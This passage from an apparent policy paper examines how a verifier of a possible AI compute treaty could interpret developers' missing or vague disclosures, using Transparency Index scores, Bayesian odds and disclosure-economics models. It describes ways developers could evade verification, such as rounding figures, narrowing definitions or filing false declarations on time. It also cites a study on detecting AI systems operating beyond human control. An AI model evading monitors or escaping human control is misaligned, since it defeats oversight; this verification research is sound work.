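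Past practice is a poor guide when a developer's business changes. The Index scored Mistral in 2024 for Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, and in 2025 for Medium 3, a closed one. Closed products come with fewer disclosures, so the drop in Mistral's score mostly reflects a decision about what to sell. New developers have no past practice to compare against. Even for older ones, the result depends on which year the verifier starts from. AI21 kept its compute secret before 2024, disclosed it for one model, and withheld it again in 2025, so the 2025 silence is a departure only when compared with 2024.

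A developer that expects an agreement can also grow secretive before its government signs. If negotiations last two years, it can drop one figure from each new system card until none remain, and its silence on the day of signature will count as normal. Disclosure can keep shrinking after signature if the verifier updates the baseline every year. AI21 gave exact numbers of each chip in 2024, but in 2025 it gave a rounded total and a split of roughly 60:40 between Nvidia and Google. The vaguer answer still earned the point. A developer could become slightly vaguer every year without ever making a change large enough to question.

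### A worked example from the Transparency Index

A verifier can combine the two comparisons by measuring how much each company's score changed from its own past level and subtracting the typical change in the industry. Wan and colleagues list six companies whose scores fell between 2024 and 2025: Amazon by 2 points, Anthropic by 5, Google by 6, OpenAI by 14, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37. The median of these falls is 10 points. Meta fell 19 points more than the median and Mistral 27 more, while the other four companies were within 8 points of it.

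The list leaves out three of the nine companies that the Index scored in both years. AI21's score rose from 25 to 75 in 2024, according to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), and then fell by 9. Writer and IBM improved, and leaving them out makes a fall look more normal than it was. For all nine, the median change is a fall of 6 points, and Meta and Mistral fell 23 and 31 points further than that.

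| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Compared with the median change | Model scored in 2024, then 2025 | Own report in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | +37 | Granite, Granite 3.3 | Yes |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | +22 | Palmyra X, Palmyra X5 | Yes |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | +4 | Titan Text Express, Nova Premier | Yes |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | +1 | Claude 3, Claude 4 | No |
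| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | 0 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Gemini 2.5 | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | −3 | Jurassic-2, Jamba 1.6 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | −8 | GPT-4, o3 | Yes |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | −23 | Llama 2, Llama 4 | Yes |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | −31 | Mistral 7B, Medium 3 | No |

IBM is furthest from the median, so a test based only on unusual changes would first flag the developer that had become the most open. The table also shows how companies could make one another's secrecy look more normal by becoming less open together. If IBM and Writer had fallen as far as Meta and Mistral did, the median fall would have been 14 points, and Meta's excess would have shrunk from 23 points to 15 without any change at Meta.

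None of these figures is evidence of wrongdoing, since there was no agreement to breach. The changes also measure secrecy imperfectly, because the Index team changed most of its 100 indicators. It kept nine the same, derived 36 from old ones and wrote 55 new ones. A company could therefore lose at most nine points on unchanged indicators, so at least 28 of Mistral's 37 lost points, and at least 20 of Meta's 29, came from new or altered ones.

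Many of the new questions were harder. In 2024 a company could earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimised in the later stages of training. Other rules became more lenient. In 2024 AI21 got no point for writing that its contracts did not let it publish details of how it protects the people who prepare its data. Under the 2025 rule on contracts, the same answer might have earned one.

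Anthropic and Mistral also stopped submitting their own reports, so in 2025 the Index team had to compile their answers from public documents. All nine companies had written reports in 2024, when the companies in the Index disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The change could account for a large part of Mistral's fall, but Anthropic lost only 5 points, probably in part because it went over its draft scores with the team at length. A verifier who doesn't account for missing reports might read a lack of time for a questionnaire as a decision to hide something.

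Meta did submit a report, and its score fell partly because it disclosed less. It published no technical report for Llama 4, and it stopped describing the stages of training, the instructions it gives to people who create data, and the behaviours it restricts. Wan and colleagues connect such losses to AI's change from a research field into a commercial market. Meta lost another point because it had said that it used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips for Llama 2 but gave only chip-hours for Llama 4, though chip-hours are more useful to a verifier checking a compute limit.

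A developer can also raise its total by publishing a great deal about harmless matters. A company could withhold all nine indicators on compute and all five on the properties of its data and still score 86. Of the 16 points that Writer gained, 11 concerned what happens after release, such as usage policies and customer support. AI21 withheld its training compute and still came third. A company that wants a good score will naturally answer the easy questions first, and high scores have commercial value. AI21 advertised its 2024 result as setting it apart from competitors.

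### What the developer has promised

Judging a developer by its own promises is fairer to it than comparing it with other companies, because the developer chose the standard. It cannot object that its circumstances differ from a competitor's, and the verifier needs no information about other companies. Google was very late in publishing a model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5. Stanford HAI notes that British lawmakers questioned the delay in light of Google's public commitments to release these documents. In the table above, Google's score fell by exactly the median amount, so comparing scores would not have singled it out.

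The verifier can take the data for this baseline from its register of commitments. The main weakness is that published safety frameworks contain little that would help enforce a compute limit. Developers can also rewrite their commitments, as Anthropic has done several times, and a company can change a deadline before it arrives.

The obvious way for a developer to manipulate this baseline is to make vague promises, since it can never be late with something it only "may" publish. If verifiers treat missed promises as suspicious, lawyers will advise developers to make fewer of them or to use words such as "aim" and "where appropriate". A verifier should note when a precise promise becomes vague, because that change is visible even though the new promise may be impossible to break.

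### What an agreement obliges a party to declare

When a compulsory declaration is missing, the verifier can treat the omission itself as a failure to comply, as with the telemetry tapes under START I. The duty is the same for open and secretive companies, including those founded after the agreement took effect. To judge compliance, the verifier needs the list of required items, a log of what arrived and when, and a second source to check the contents against.

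The second source matters because a false declaration can look like compliance. A developer in breach that used 3 × 10^24 operations but declares 6 × 10^23 has still submitted the right form on time. The baseline also covers only the items that the drafters thought to include, and it is of no use before the agreement enters into force.

Even an honest figure can be too imprecise. The Index asks for compute to one significant figure, so a declared 10^24 could mean anything from 9.5 × 10^23 to 1.5 × 10^24, a range that spans the proposed limit. The agreement would have to require a more exact number near the limit, or treat a rounded one as a reason to ask for more detail.

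Definitions give a party more room to understate its compute without lying. The Index has separate questions for the final training run and for all the compute used to build the model, including experiments. For Granite, for example, IBM spent $2 million on the final pre-training run, $2 million on searching for good training settings, and $2 million on later training and its experiments. If compute followed the same proportions, a developer that declared 6 × 10^23 operations for pre-training alone would have used 1.8 × 10^24 in total. It could truthfully say it had answered the question as it understood it. A party could also bury the relevant number in thousands of pages of other material.

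### Why openness can count against a developer

Baselines that depend on past disclosures expose an open developer to more suspicion than a closed one, because it has more disclosures that could lapse. Suppose that each disclosure has a 2% chance (a figure invented for illustration) of lapsing in a given year for an innocent reason, such as a staff change or a reorganised website, and that the lapses are independent. IBM, with 95 disclosures, would have an 85% chance of at least one lapse in a year (1 − 0.98^95), and xAI, with 14, would have a 25% chance. For compute alone, IBM's chance would be 17%, while Anthropic and OpenAI would have no disclosures that could lapse, because they met none of the nine compute indicators.

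A developer that understands this has a reason to publish less. Soviet planners had a similar problem with factory managers, who held output down because beating one year's target would raise the next year's. Here the public would lose too, because the easiest way for a developer to avoid departing from its baseline later is never to disclose the item. The effect would be strongest for voluntary surveys like the Index, because a company can decline to take part.

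The harm depends partly on how the verifier responds to a lapse. IBM would spend only an afternoon answering a question, but if the lapse led to an inspection or a public accusation, IBM's openness would do it much more harm.

### Testing the remedies

Fixing the baseline permanently on the day of signature would prevent the slow erosion that yearly updates allow, but a developer could still become more secretive before signing. An earlier reference date would help with this. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, adopted in 1997, measured most countries' emissions against 1990 levels, so a country could not get a looser limit by polluting more just before the deal.

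Suppose that an agreement signed in January 2026 used each developer's most open practice from the previous three years as its baseline. AI21 would be bound by its 2024 compute disclosure, though it answered a questionnaire only once. OpenAI would face no such requirement, because its disclosure for GPT-3 dates from 2020 and it had stopped publishing such figures by March 2023. The rule would reverse some recent losses of openness, but it would penalize the more open company and make developers even less willing to answer surveys. A fixed baseline would also become outdated. The Index team replaced more than half of its questions between its 2024 and 2025 editions because the old ones no longer fitted the technology.

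Another remedy is to require developers to notify the verifier before they stop disclosing something, and to give a reason. This alone would not separate honest developers from dishonest ones, since both could write that a new competitor had made the figure sensitive. But the reason would be on record with a date, and the verifier could check it. Amazon's answers to the Index show why the reason is necessary. In 2024 the company explained how it would warn customers about new model versions. In 2025 it said that it did not publicly disclose its versioning rules, and gave no reason. Requiring notice would also make silence more informative, because an honest company would have little to gain by not sending a short letter. Small companies may forget to send one, so the first missed notice should lead only to a reminder.

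Notice works much better with a confidential substitute, a rule that would let a developer withdraw any figure from the public as long as it gave the same figure to the verifier. AI21 could have stopped publishing its compute and sent one number in confidence. An open developer would then lose nothing by having been open, and commercial reasons for keeping a figure from rivals would no longer justify withholding it from the verifier. The rule would fail if the developer did not trust the verifier to keep the figure from a rival's government, a problem that any confidential declaration has. The rule also does nothing about companies that never disclosed the figure, so it would have to cover them too, which would make it an ordinary duty to declare.

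The better way to correct for openness is to count only the disclosures that bear on the agreement. If verifiers counted only the nine compute indicators and the five on data properties, IBM's chance of a lapse under the same 2% assumption would drop from 85% to 25%, while xAI's, with one disclosure, would be 2%, so the comparison would be less unfair but still not fair. Verifiers might instead judge the share of expected disclosures that went missing, in which case one missing item would be 1% of IBM's total and 7% of xAI's. But this would encourage developers to publish a lot of harmless material to shrink the share that a missing compute figure would represent.

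The only complete solution is to require every developer to report the same short list of items in the same form, whatever it published before. The verifier could then use past disclosures to explain a missing item, but not to decide whether the developer had to report it. How much a departure from the baseline should add to the verifier's suspicion is a separate calculation.

No remedy deals well with companies that lower the norm for disclosure together. Using the industry's practice at a past date as the baseline would prevent this in principle, but companies and governments would argue about the date, and the record would not cover new developers. A verifier could watch for several developers that stop disclosing the same item within a few months, and ask each of them separately why. Matching answers might reflect a new law, a court ruling or an agreement among the developers, and the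 first two are easy to confirm.

### American and Chinese developers

The United States and China, the two countries most important to any agreement, are hard to compare on a single scale. The nine American companies in the Index averaged 43 points, and the two Chinese ones, Alibaba and DeepSeek, averaged 29. But the American average falls to 36.5 without IBM, and to about 31 without IBM and Writer, so the national difference nearly disappears among similar companies.

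DeepSeek met four of the nine indicators on compute, the item that matters most for a compute limit, while no American frontier developer met more than two. The four were the training time, the type and number of chips, the owner of the data centre, and the way DeepSeek divides compute among its teams. The overall American lead comes mostly from information about what happens after release, such as usage, impact and accountability. Wan and colleagues warn that these categories may reflect Western assumptions. They also warn that English searches may have missed Chinese documents, though a Chinese speaker on the team did an extra round of searching to reduce this risk.

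The evidence about Chinese developers is also thin. The Index team approached at least five Chinese companies, and none wrote its own report. Baidu and 01.AI declined to take part. The two companies that the team scored anyway both release their model weights, so they are weak evidence about Chinese developers that keep their models closed. Neither had been scored before, so the Index provides no measure of whether they have become more or less open.

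Laws explain some of the difference. American and Chinese companies that sell in the European Union have the same duties there, but neither Chinese company in the Index signed the EU's voluntary code for carrying them out, while seven of the other 11 signed in full. Since 2023, China has required providers of public AI services that could influence opinion to file security assessments with regulators, so a Chinese developer may appear silent to outsiders while reporting a great deal to its government. California's confidential reports put American developers in a similar position.

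A separate norm for each country would respect these differences, but it would let each government set the baseline for its own companies. A Chinese norm based on Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose disclosures are nearly identical, could vanish if the government told both companies to stop disclosing. An American norm would be harder to change so quickly, although a federal law overriding California's would remove part of it. Two norms would also lead to the complaint that Russia and others made against the Atomic Energy Agency, that it treated parties with identical obligations differently.

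A verifier using a single industry norm would judge Chinese developers largely by American customs, because nine of the 13 companies in the Index are American. The best solution is for the United States and China to report the same few items to the same body, and for each developer's public record to be compared only with its own past. This would show when a company changed its behaviour without interfering with national customs.

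### Which baseline suits which information

The right baseline varies by item, so a verifier should choose one for each. The third column gives the best available standard until an agreement is in force.

| Information | Most suitable baseline | Until an agreement is in force | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Compulsory declaration, with precise figures near the limit | The developer's past practice, since most of the industry is silent | A developer that never published a figure has no past practice to depart from |
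| Training data | Compulsory declaration, with supervised access | Legal duties to publish summaries | Summaries are too general to show what is missing |
| Model weights | The developer's past practice | The same | A move to closed products looks like a departure |
| Capability results | Industry practice, since 12 of 13 companies publish them | The same | Several companies could stop together |
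| Risk and safeguard results | The developer's promises and legal duties | The same | Vague wording, and the developer's freedom to rewrite its promises |
| Internal and unreleased models | Compulsory declaration | Promises, where a developer has made any | Outsiders rarely know that a model exists |

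## Calculating how much a departure should count

After choosing a baseline and finding a departure from it, a verifier still has to decide how much more likely a breach has become. The arithmetic is short, but the inputs are hard to estimate. No AI agreement exists, so there is no data on how often developers under one would miss a declaration. The probabilities below are therefore assumptions, chosen to be plausible and easy to follow. The calculation is still useful because it shows which assumptions change the answer a great deal and which hardly matter.

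### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose that the verifier thinks, before looking at any disclosures, that a developer has a 2% chance of being in breach. This is its prior. As odds, it is 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then needs one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds after the observation. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if there is a breach than if there is none. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 1/49 give a probability of 1/50, or 2%.

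In the invented case, the developer's lawyers declined to say how many operations a training run took. If a developer in breach would withhold the figure 95% of the time and a complying one 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 95/90, or 1.06, and the refusal raises the probability of a breach only from 2% to 2.1%. The 90% assumption is close to real practice, since 11 of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index (85%) withheld the figure when there was no agreement to breach.

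Developers in breach may miss a compulsory declaration, or they may file on time with a false or incomplete figure. If 30% of them miss it, and 5% of complying developers also miss it because someone forgot or a lawyer was slow, then a missed declaration is 6 times as likely from a developer in breach. It raises the odds of a breach from 1:49 to 6:49, and the probability from 2% to 10.9%.

Counting developers gives the same answer. Of 1,000 developers, 20 are in breach, and six of those miss the declaration. Of the 980 that comply, 49 miss it. That makes 55 developers that miss the declaration, and the odds are still about eight to one that any one of them is complying.

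An on-time declaration is weak evidence against a breach, because most developers in breach would also declare on time. Its likelihood ratio is 70/95, or 0.74, which lowers the probability of a breach from 2% to 1.5%.

A longer clean record may not lower the probability of a breach either. If every quarter were an independent test, four on-time declarations would reduce it to 0.6%. But a developer that files a false figure in March will probably file another in June. Suppose that 30% of developers in breach never file and 70% always file something false. After a clean year the ratio is 0.70/0.81, and the probability is 1.7%, slightly higher than after one clean quarter. It is higher because about 19% of complying developers would have missed at least one deadline by then, which makes a perfect year slightly less typical of them than a perfect quarter.

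In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) writes Bayes' theorem as a ratio of the same kind and defines a neutral signal as one that is equally probable whatever the truth is, so it leaves every prior unchanged. A developer's refusal to publish a compute figure is very nearly neutral.

The ratio also has a ceiling, because a developer in breach cannot refuse more than 100% of the time. The ceiling is one divided by the refusal rate among complying developers. If 90% of them refuse, the ceiling is 1.11, and a refusal can raise a 2% prior to at most about 2.2%. In the earlier example of the Biological Weapons Convention, 80 of 180 innocent states sent no return, so the ceiling was 2.25.

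### False alarms

Suppose twenty developers report every quarter and all of them comply. They owe 80 declarations a year, and at a 5% rate they miss four, so the verifier would get four false alarms a year. Over five years, 64% of the developers would miss at least one declaration, so a rule that treated every missed declaration as a violation would accuse most of the industry.

Suppose one of the twenty is in breach. It misses an average of 1.2 declarations a year and the other nineteen together miss 3.8, so the verifier sees an average of five alarms instead of four. The verifier cannot detect the breach from the yearly total, because chance alone would often produce anything from two to six alarms.

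A reminder improves the figures considerably. If four-fifths of the complying developers that missed the deadline file after a reminder, but only a fifth of the late developers in breach do, then 1% of all complying developers and 24% of all those in breach still have not filed. The ratio between these shares rises from 6 to 24, the probability of breach rises to 33%, and false alarms fall from four a year to fewer than one. The verifier has to send about twenty reminder emails over five years.

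The verifier should count items that arrive as well as items that don't. If a declaration has three parts and the developer sends two, multiplying 6 by 0.74 once for each part received gives 3.3 and a probability of 6.2%. This assumes that developers in breach omit parts at random, which they probably don't. A developer hiding a prohibited run has a reason to leave out its compute but not its list of cloud providers, so the verifier should give credit only for parts that might have exposed the breach.

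### Departures with a common cause

If a developer misses two declarations and the misses are independent, the verifier multiplies their ratios. Six times six is 36, so the odds become 36 to 49, a probability of 42%. A third independent miss would raise it to about 82%.

Two misses by the same developer are often not independent, because they share an innocent cause. For example, if the employee who prepares the declarations has left, a complying developer that missed the first declaration will probably miss the second as well. If, after a first miss, complying developers miss the second 60% of the time and developers in breach miss it 80% of the time, the second miss has a ratio of only 1.33. Together the two misses give a ratio of 8 and a 14% probability of breach, a third of what simple multiplication produced.

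Several developers can also miss a deadline for the same reason. If eight of the twenty miss the same declaration in the same quarter, when the verifier would expect one, the likely explanation is a change in the form, a court ruling or a public holiday, and the 5% rate no longer applies to that quarter. Suppose 40% of complying developers missed the deadline. A developer in breach that was exposed to the same cause, in addition to its own 30% chance of missing the deadline, would have a 58% chance of missing it (1 − 0.7 × 0.6). The ratio falls to 1.45 (58% ÷ 40%), and each of the eight has a 2.9% probability of being in breach.

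Evidence from someone other than the developer is much less likely to share an innocent cause with a missed declaration. Suppose a cloud provider's records show more chip use than the developer has ever declared, and that this happens with 50% of developers in breach and 2% of the others. The ratio for the records is 25. Combined with one missed declaration, the ratio is 150 and the probability of a breach is 75%. An employee's departure could explain the missed declaration, but not why the provider's records disagree with earlier declarations.

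### Which assumptions matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time. The last column assumes twenty complying developers that report every quarter.

| Case | Likelihood ratio of a miss | Probability after a miss | Probability after an on-time declaration | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: prior 2%; miss rate 30% in breach, 5% complying | 6 | 10.9% | 1.5% | 4 |
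| Prior 0.5% | 6 | 2.9% | 0.4% | 4 |
| Prior 10% | 6 | 40% | 7.6% | 4 |
| Miss rate in breach 10% | 2 | 3.9% | 1.9% | 4 |
| Miss rate in breach 60% | 12 | 19.7% | 0.9% | 4 |
| Miss rate complying 1% | 30 | 38% | 1.4% | 0.8 |
| Miss rate complying 20% | 1.5 | 3.0% | 1.8% | 16 |

A verifier gains most from lowering the miss rate among complying developers. Reducing it from 5% to 1% raises the probability of breach after a missed declaration to 38%. If it stayed at 5%, that probability would reach only 29% even if every developer in breach missed its declaration. A verifier can lower the rate among complying developers with simple forms and reminders, but has little influence over the rate among developers in breach.

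The prior matters just as much, and nobody can measure it. Two governments with priors of 0.5% and 10% will look at the same missed declaration and arrive at 2.9% and 40%. They could still agree that the ratio is about 6, because it depends on how developers behave, not on how much one government trusts another. A joint verifier would do better to report the ratio and let each party apply its own prior. Milgrom proves a related result, that an observation with a higher ratio should worry everyone more, whatever prior they start from. So the two governments should at least agree on which departures are the most serious.

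The miss rate for developers in breach is the assumption most likely to go out of date. Once developers know that a missing form attracts attention, those in breach will file on time and falsify the contents. If their miss rate falls to 10%, the ratio for a miss is only 2. But complying developers would also become more careful. If their miss rate fell to 1%, the ratio would be 10, and a miss would be stronger evidence of breach than it was at the start. Which group adapts more is an empirical question, so the verifier should re-estimate both rates each year.

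### Why free disclosure makes silence bad news

The calculations so far assumed a rate at which complying developers stay silent. Economists have tried to derive such rates from the incentives of whoever holds the information, and their models explain why the same refusal can be strong evidence against the party refusing in one setting and no evidence in another.

Milgrom describes a "persuasion game" between an interested party, such as a regulated firm, and a decision-maker, such as its regulator. In his main example, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He may conceal any of them but cannot lie. The buyer knows this, and buys more if he thinks the product is better. Milgrom shows that the buyer will assume the worst about anything the salesman withholds, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. He credits essentially the same argument to Sanford Grossman, who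 published his version in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981).

Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose that only students above 3.8 reveal their grades. An employer would then assume that a silent student has 2.9, the average of the rest. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 look worse than they are, so they gain by revealing their grades. Once they do, the remaining silent students average 2.45, and those above 2.45 gain by revealing theirs. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a student with exactly 2.0 has no reason to disclose.

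Suppose AI developers were in the same position. A developer well under the compute limit would reveal its figure, and developers with slightly higher figures would follow. Only those over the limit would stay silent, so a refusal would show that a developer had exceeded it.

Full disclosure plainly doesn't describe the industry, where nearly everyone is silent. The argument requires that disclosure be free, that the disclosed facts be verifiable, and that the decision-maker know something is missing. Milgrom notes that the buyer in his model can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." An AI verifier without its own evidence can't do that, and disclosing a compute figure costs a developer something even if it has complied.

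### Adding a cost of disclosure

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the model. The cost may be the expense of proving a figure or the harm done when competitors learn it. Smith teaches a simple version that takes only a few lines.

Let x measure how reassuring the withheld figure would be to the verifier, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, with every value equally likely. Each developer knows its own x and wants the highest possible rating from the verifier. A developer that discloses gets a rating of x but loses c by disclosing, so it ends up with x − c. The verifier can't tell the silent developers apart, so it rates them all at their average x.

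Developers with a high x will disclose and those with a low x will not, so there is some threshold T between them. The silent developers are spread evenly from 0 to T, and their average is T/2. A developer exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between disclosing, which is worth T − c, and staying silent, which is worth T/2. Therefore

T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c.

Developers below 2c stay silent. If c is 0.1, a fifth of all developers are silent, and the verifier rates them at 0.1, far below the overall average of 0.5. If c is 0.5, all developers are silent and their average is 0.5, so the verifier learns nothing from silence. In general, the gap between a silent developer's rating and the overall average is 0.5 − c, so the verifier learns less from silence as c rises.

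If the developers in breach are the 2% with the lowest x, all of them stay silent whenever c is 0.01 or more. The chance that a silent developer is in breach is then 2% divided by the share of developers that are silent.

| Cost of disclosure (c) | Share of developers silent | Rating of a silent developer | Chance that a silent developer is in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.45 | 90% | 0.45 | 2.2% |
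| 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 0.05 | 20% |
| 0.02 | 4% | 0.02 | 50% |

The second row is close to the case of the lawyers' letter. When 90% of developers withhold their compute figures from the public, nearly all of them must have a lot to lose by publishing them, so a refusal barely changes the verifier's estimate. The fourth row is close to the case of the missed declaration, although the silent developers in the model chose to stay silent, while the 5% of complying developers who missed the declaration did so by accident.

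### What a confidential channel changes

The cost of disclosure in the model, c, depends on who receives the figure. A developer that publishes its compute reveals it to every competitor, while one that declares it in confidence reveals it only to the verifier. If confidential declaration lowers c from 0.45 to 0.1, the share of silent developers falls from 90% to 20%, and the chance that a silent developer is in breach rises from 2.2% to 10%. The same refusal is then stronger evidence of a breach because far fewer innocent developers have a reason to refuse.

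This is a strong argument for offering developers a confidential channel before asking them anything difficult. The verifier then gets either an answer or a refusal that is stronger evidence than a refusal to publish. But if the developer expects the figure to reach a rival's government, c stays high and the refusal remains weak evidence.

Zhu, in *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of slides on the original article, also notes that the commercial cost of disclosing information may fall as it ages, and that the threshold for disclosing it falls as well. She connects this to delays in companies' accounting reports. A verifier could therefore ask again later. A developer that declines to disclose the compute for a model it launched last month may be protecting its methods, but that explanation is much weaker for a model it withdrew two years ago.

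### Developers with different costs

The simple model assumes that every developer has the same cost and that the verifier knows it. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) instead lets costs differ between companies, and assumes that each company knows its own cost while outsiders can only guess it.

Suppose that half the developers have a cost of 0.05 and half have a cost of 0.5, and that the verifier cannot tell which is which. With the same even spread of x, the rating of a silent developer is the square root of the average squared cost, about 0.36. The low-cost developers disclose only if their x is above 0.41, whereas the threshold would be 0.1 if the verifier knew their cost. Many developers with little to protect can therefore hide among those with real secrets. Overall, 63% of developers are silent, compared with 55% if every developer had the average cost, and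 the chance that a silent one is in breach is only 3.2%. Bertomeu and colleagues find more generally that greater uncertainty about costs makes disclosure less likely when costs are low or the facts are very uncertain.

A verifier can reduce this problem by working out which developers, like IBM, have little to lose by publishing.

Disclosure costs may also rise with x, which makes the problem worse. A very low compute figure would reassure a verifier most, but it would also reveal that the developer has unusually efficient methods. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which good news about a company makes another party more likely to act against it. In some outcomes of the model, the company discloses only moderate values. Applied to AI, this would mean that developers with ordinary figures disclose, while the most efficient developers stay silent, like those in breach.

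However, Bertomeu and colleagues show that every company may disclose despite a positive cost if the worst cases are bad enough. Suppose c = 0.5, at which nobody disclosed in the simple model, and the 2% in breach have an x of −50 because the verifier regards a breach as a disaster. If everyone were silent, the average would be about −0.51 (0.98 × 0.5 − 0.02 × 50). Even the least reassuring complying developer, with an x of 0, would do slightly better by disclosing, which would leave it with −0.5. All the complying developers therefore disclose, and silence becomes proof of a breach. But this works only if a low rating hurts the developer. If silence leads to nothing worse than a second polite request, developers with valuable methods will stay silent.

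### Missing records and limited responses

A developer may also be silent because it doesn't have the figure. It can't prove that it doesn't, so a developer with an unwelcome figure can pretend not to have one. Ronald Dye modeled this problem in 1985, and Bertomeu and colleagues treat his model as the special case of theirs in which disclosure costs either nothing or an infinite amount.

A few developers that have no figure make it possible for many others to withhold a poor one. If x is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and disclosure is free, the share of developers that stay silent is the square root of the share that have no figure. If 5% have no figure, 22% stay silent, because another 17% have a poor figure and withhold it. The chance that a silent developer is in breach is then about 9%, compared with near certainty if every developer had a figure.

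Having no record of the computing used is a weak excuse for the final training run of a large model, since a developer that has spent millions of dollars on it will have records. European law already requires providers to keep the figure on file. The excuse is stronger for the total including experiments, which many teams may have run on shared machines without anyone adding up the computing used. An agreement can remove the excuse by requiring developers to keep these records.

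The result also depends on the verifier's options. Milgrom's buyer can buy a little less as he grows a little more suspicious, but a verifier may only be able to inspect or not. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) examines such cases, including a policymaker who chooses among a few alternatives, and describes earlier findings that full disclosure can fail in these cases even when it is free.

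Suppose the verifier inspects only when the chance of a breach exceeds 5%. With a 2% prior, it never inspects as long as at least 40% of developers stay silent, because 2% divided by 40% is 5%. Complying developers then gain nothing by answering, since nobody is inspecting them. A range of responses, starting with a question and a deadline, would give complying developers a reason to answer.

### Whether people read silence this way

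The models assume that the verifier draws the right conclusion from silence, but people often don't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders decided whether to disclose information and receivers responded to what they saw. The senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts. But many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback.

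The receivers' leniency affected how much the senders withheld. Jin and colleagues found that withholding was strongly related to how senders expected receivers to react, and that these expectations were accurate on average. In the simple model with c = 0.1, if a verifier rated every silent developer at the overall average of 0.5, silence would be worthwhile for 60% of developers instead of 20%. With more developers silent, the chance that a silent developer is in breach would fall from 10% to 3.3%, and the lenient rating would become more accurate.

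A verifier would have trouble learning from feedback, because it would rarely find out which silent developers had been in breach. It could practise on past cases whose outcomes are now public, or on invented ones.

The experiment may be a poor guide to governments, though. Its participants had no history with one another, while an American official judging a Chinese laboratory, or the reverse, is already very suspicious. Such officials may well make the opposite mistake and treat ordinary commercial silence as a sign of guilt. Estimating the ratio before anyone knows which developer it will apply to guards against both errors.

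### Absence as a screening signal

Investigators who work with public sources already treat missing information as a clue, and their experience supports using it cautiously. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, June 2026) draws on a literature review and interviews with 14 specialists to examine how outsiders could detect AI systems operating beyond human control. One technique it assesses, "absence analysis", uses the same reasoning as judging a departure from a baseline, although the paper is not about treaty breaches.

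The technique is to look for an online identity that lacks the usual traces, such as old accounts or profiles on other platforms. One investigator said that finding nothing about a subject was now "suspicious in itself", which he would not have said a decade ago. More information is now normally available about a person, so a gap stands out more. Likewise, a missing compute figure would stand out only if most developers published one.

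Bollinger and colleagues conclude that absence analysis is useful for screening but should not be a main method of detection, because it produces too many false positives and investigators often lack access to the data they need. Someone who values privacy can look just like an artificial identity. A sophisticated operator can invent an account history, so the method misses some of the cases that matter most. Under an AI agreement, it could likewise flag a secretive developer that complies and miss a developer in breach that files a false declaration on time.

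A screening signal helps an investigator decide where to look next but does not establish what happened. Under the assumed numbers, a missed declaration raises the probability of wrongdoing from 2% to 10.9%. That is a good reason to examine one developer before another, but it leaves an 89% chance that the developer has done nothing wrong.

Bollinger and colleagues also recommend treating AI companies as interested parties, even when their safety reports are technically accurate, and checking their claims against independent technical evidence. This matters for the models above, which assume that a party may stay silent but cannot lie. If a verifier rewards disclosure without checking it, developers in breach will mostly learn to make the required disclosures without revealing the breach.

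The experts interviewed for the paper about AI behaviour considered anomaly detection, which flags anything outside the normal range, the most practical method. One called it the best available approach to threats that nobody has seen before. But according to other interviews, its record in cybersecurity is mixed, and human-compiled lists of known threat patterns have historically worked better. The equivalent for an agreement would be a short list of specific departures, like the "warning signs" that the Senate committee wanted for SALT II, with an estimated ratio for each departure.

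## Checking real departures for innocent causes

How strongly a departure from the baseline suggests a breach depends largely on how often complying developers also depart from it, and why. Several episodes since 2018 show some possible reasons. No international agreement on AI development was in force during any of them, so a verifier that treated one as a sign of a breach would have raised a false alarm.

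The same five questions apply to each episode:

1. Which baseline did the developer depart from?
2. What did the developer say about it?
3. What else could explain it?
4. What came out later?
5. What should a verifier have asked?

Most of the episodes concern safety documents, which rarely give a compute figure. A company might miss a compute declaration for quite different reasons.

### Late and missing system cards in 2025

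Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and claimed that it led common benchmarks by a wide margin, but did not publish a system card, which Google calls a model card. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that this appeared to break promises Google had made at the White House in 2023, under a G7 code of conduct the same year, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The omission also departed from industry practice, because leading developers usually published such documents with their strongest models.

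On 2 April a Google spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but did not answer when asked whether the British or American government's AI institute had tested it. Under the Seoul commitments, companies may keep sensitive commercial information from the public but are expected to share it with their home governments, so a verifier could have asked the US government whether it had received any such information from Google.

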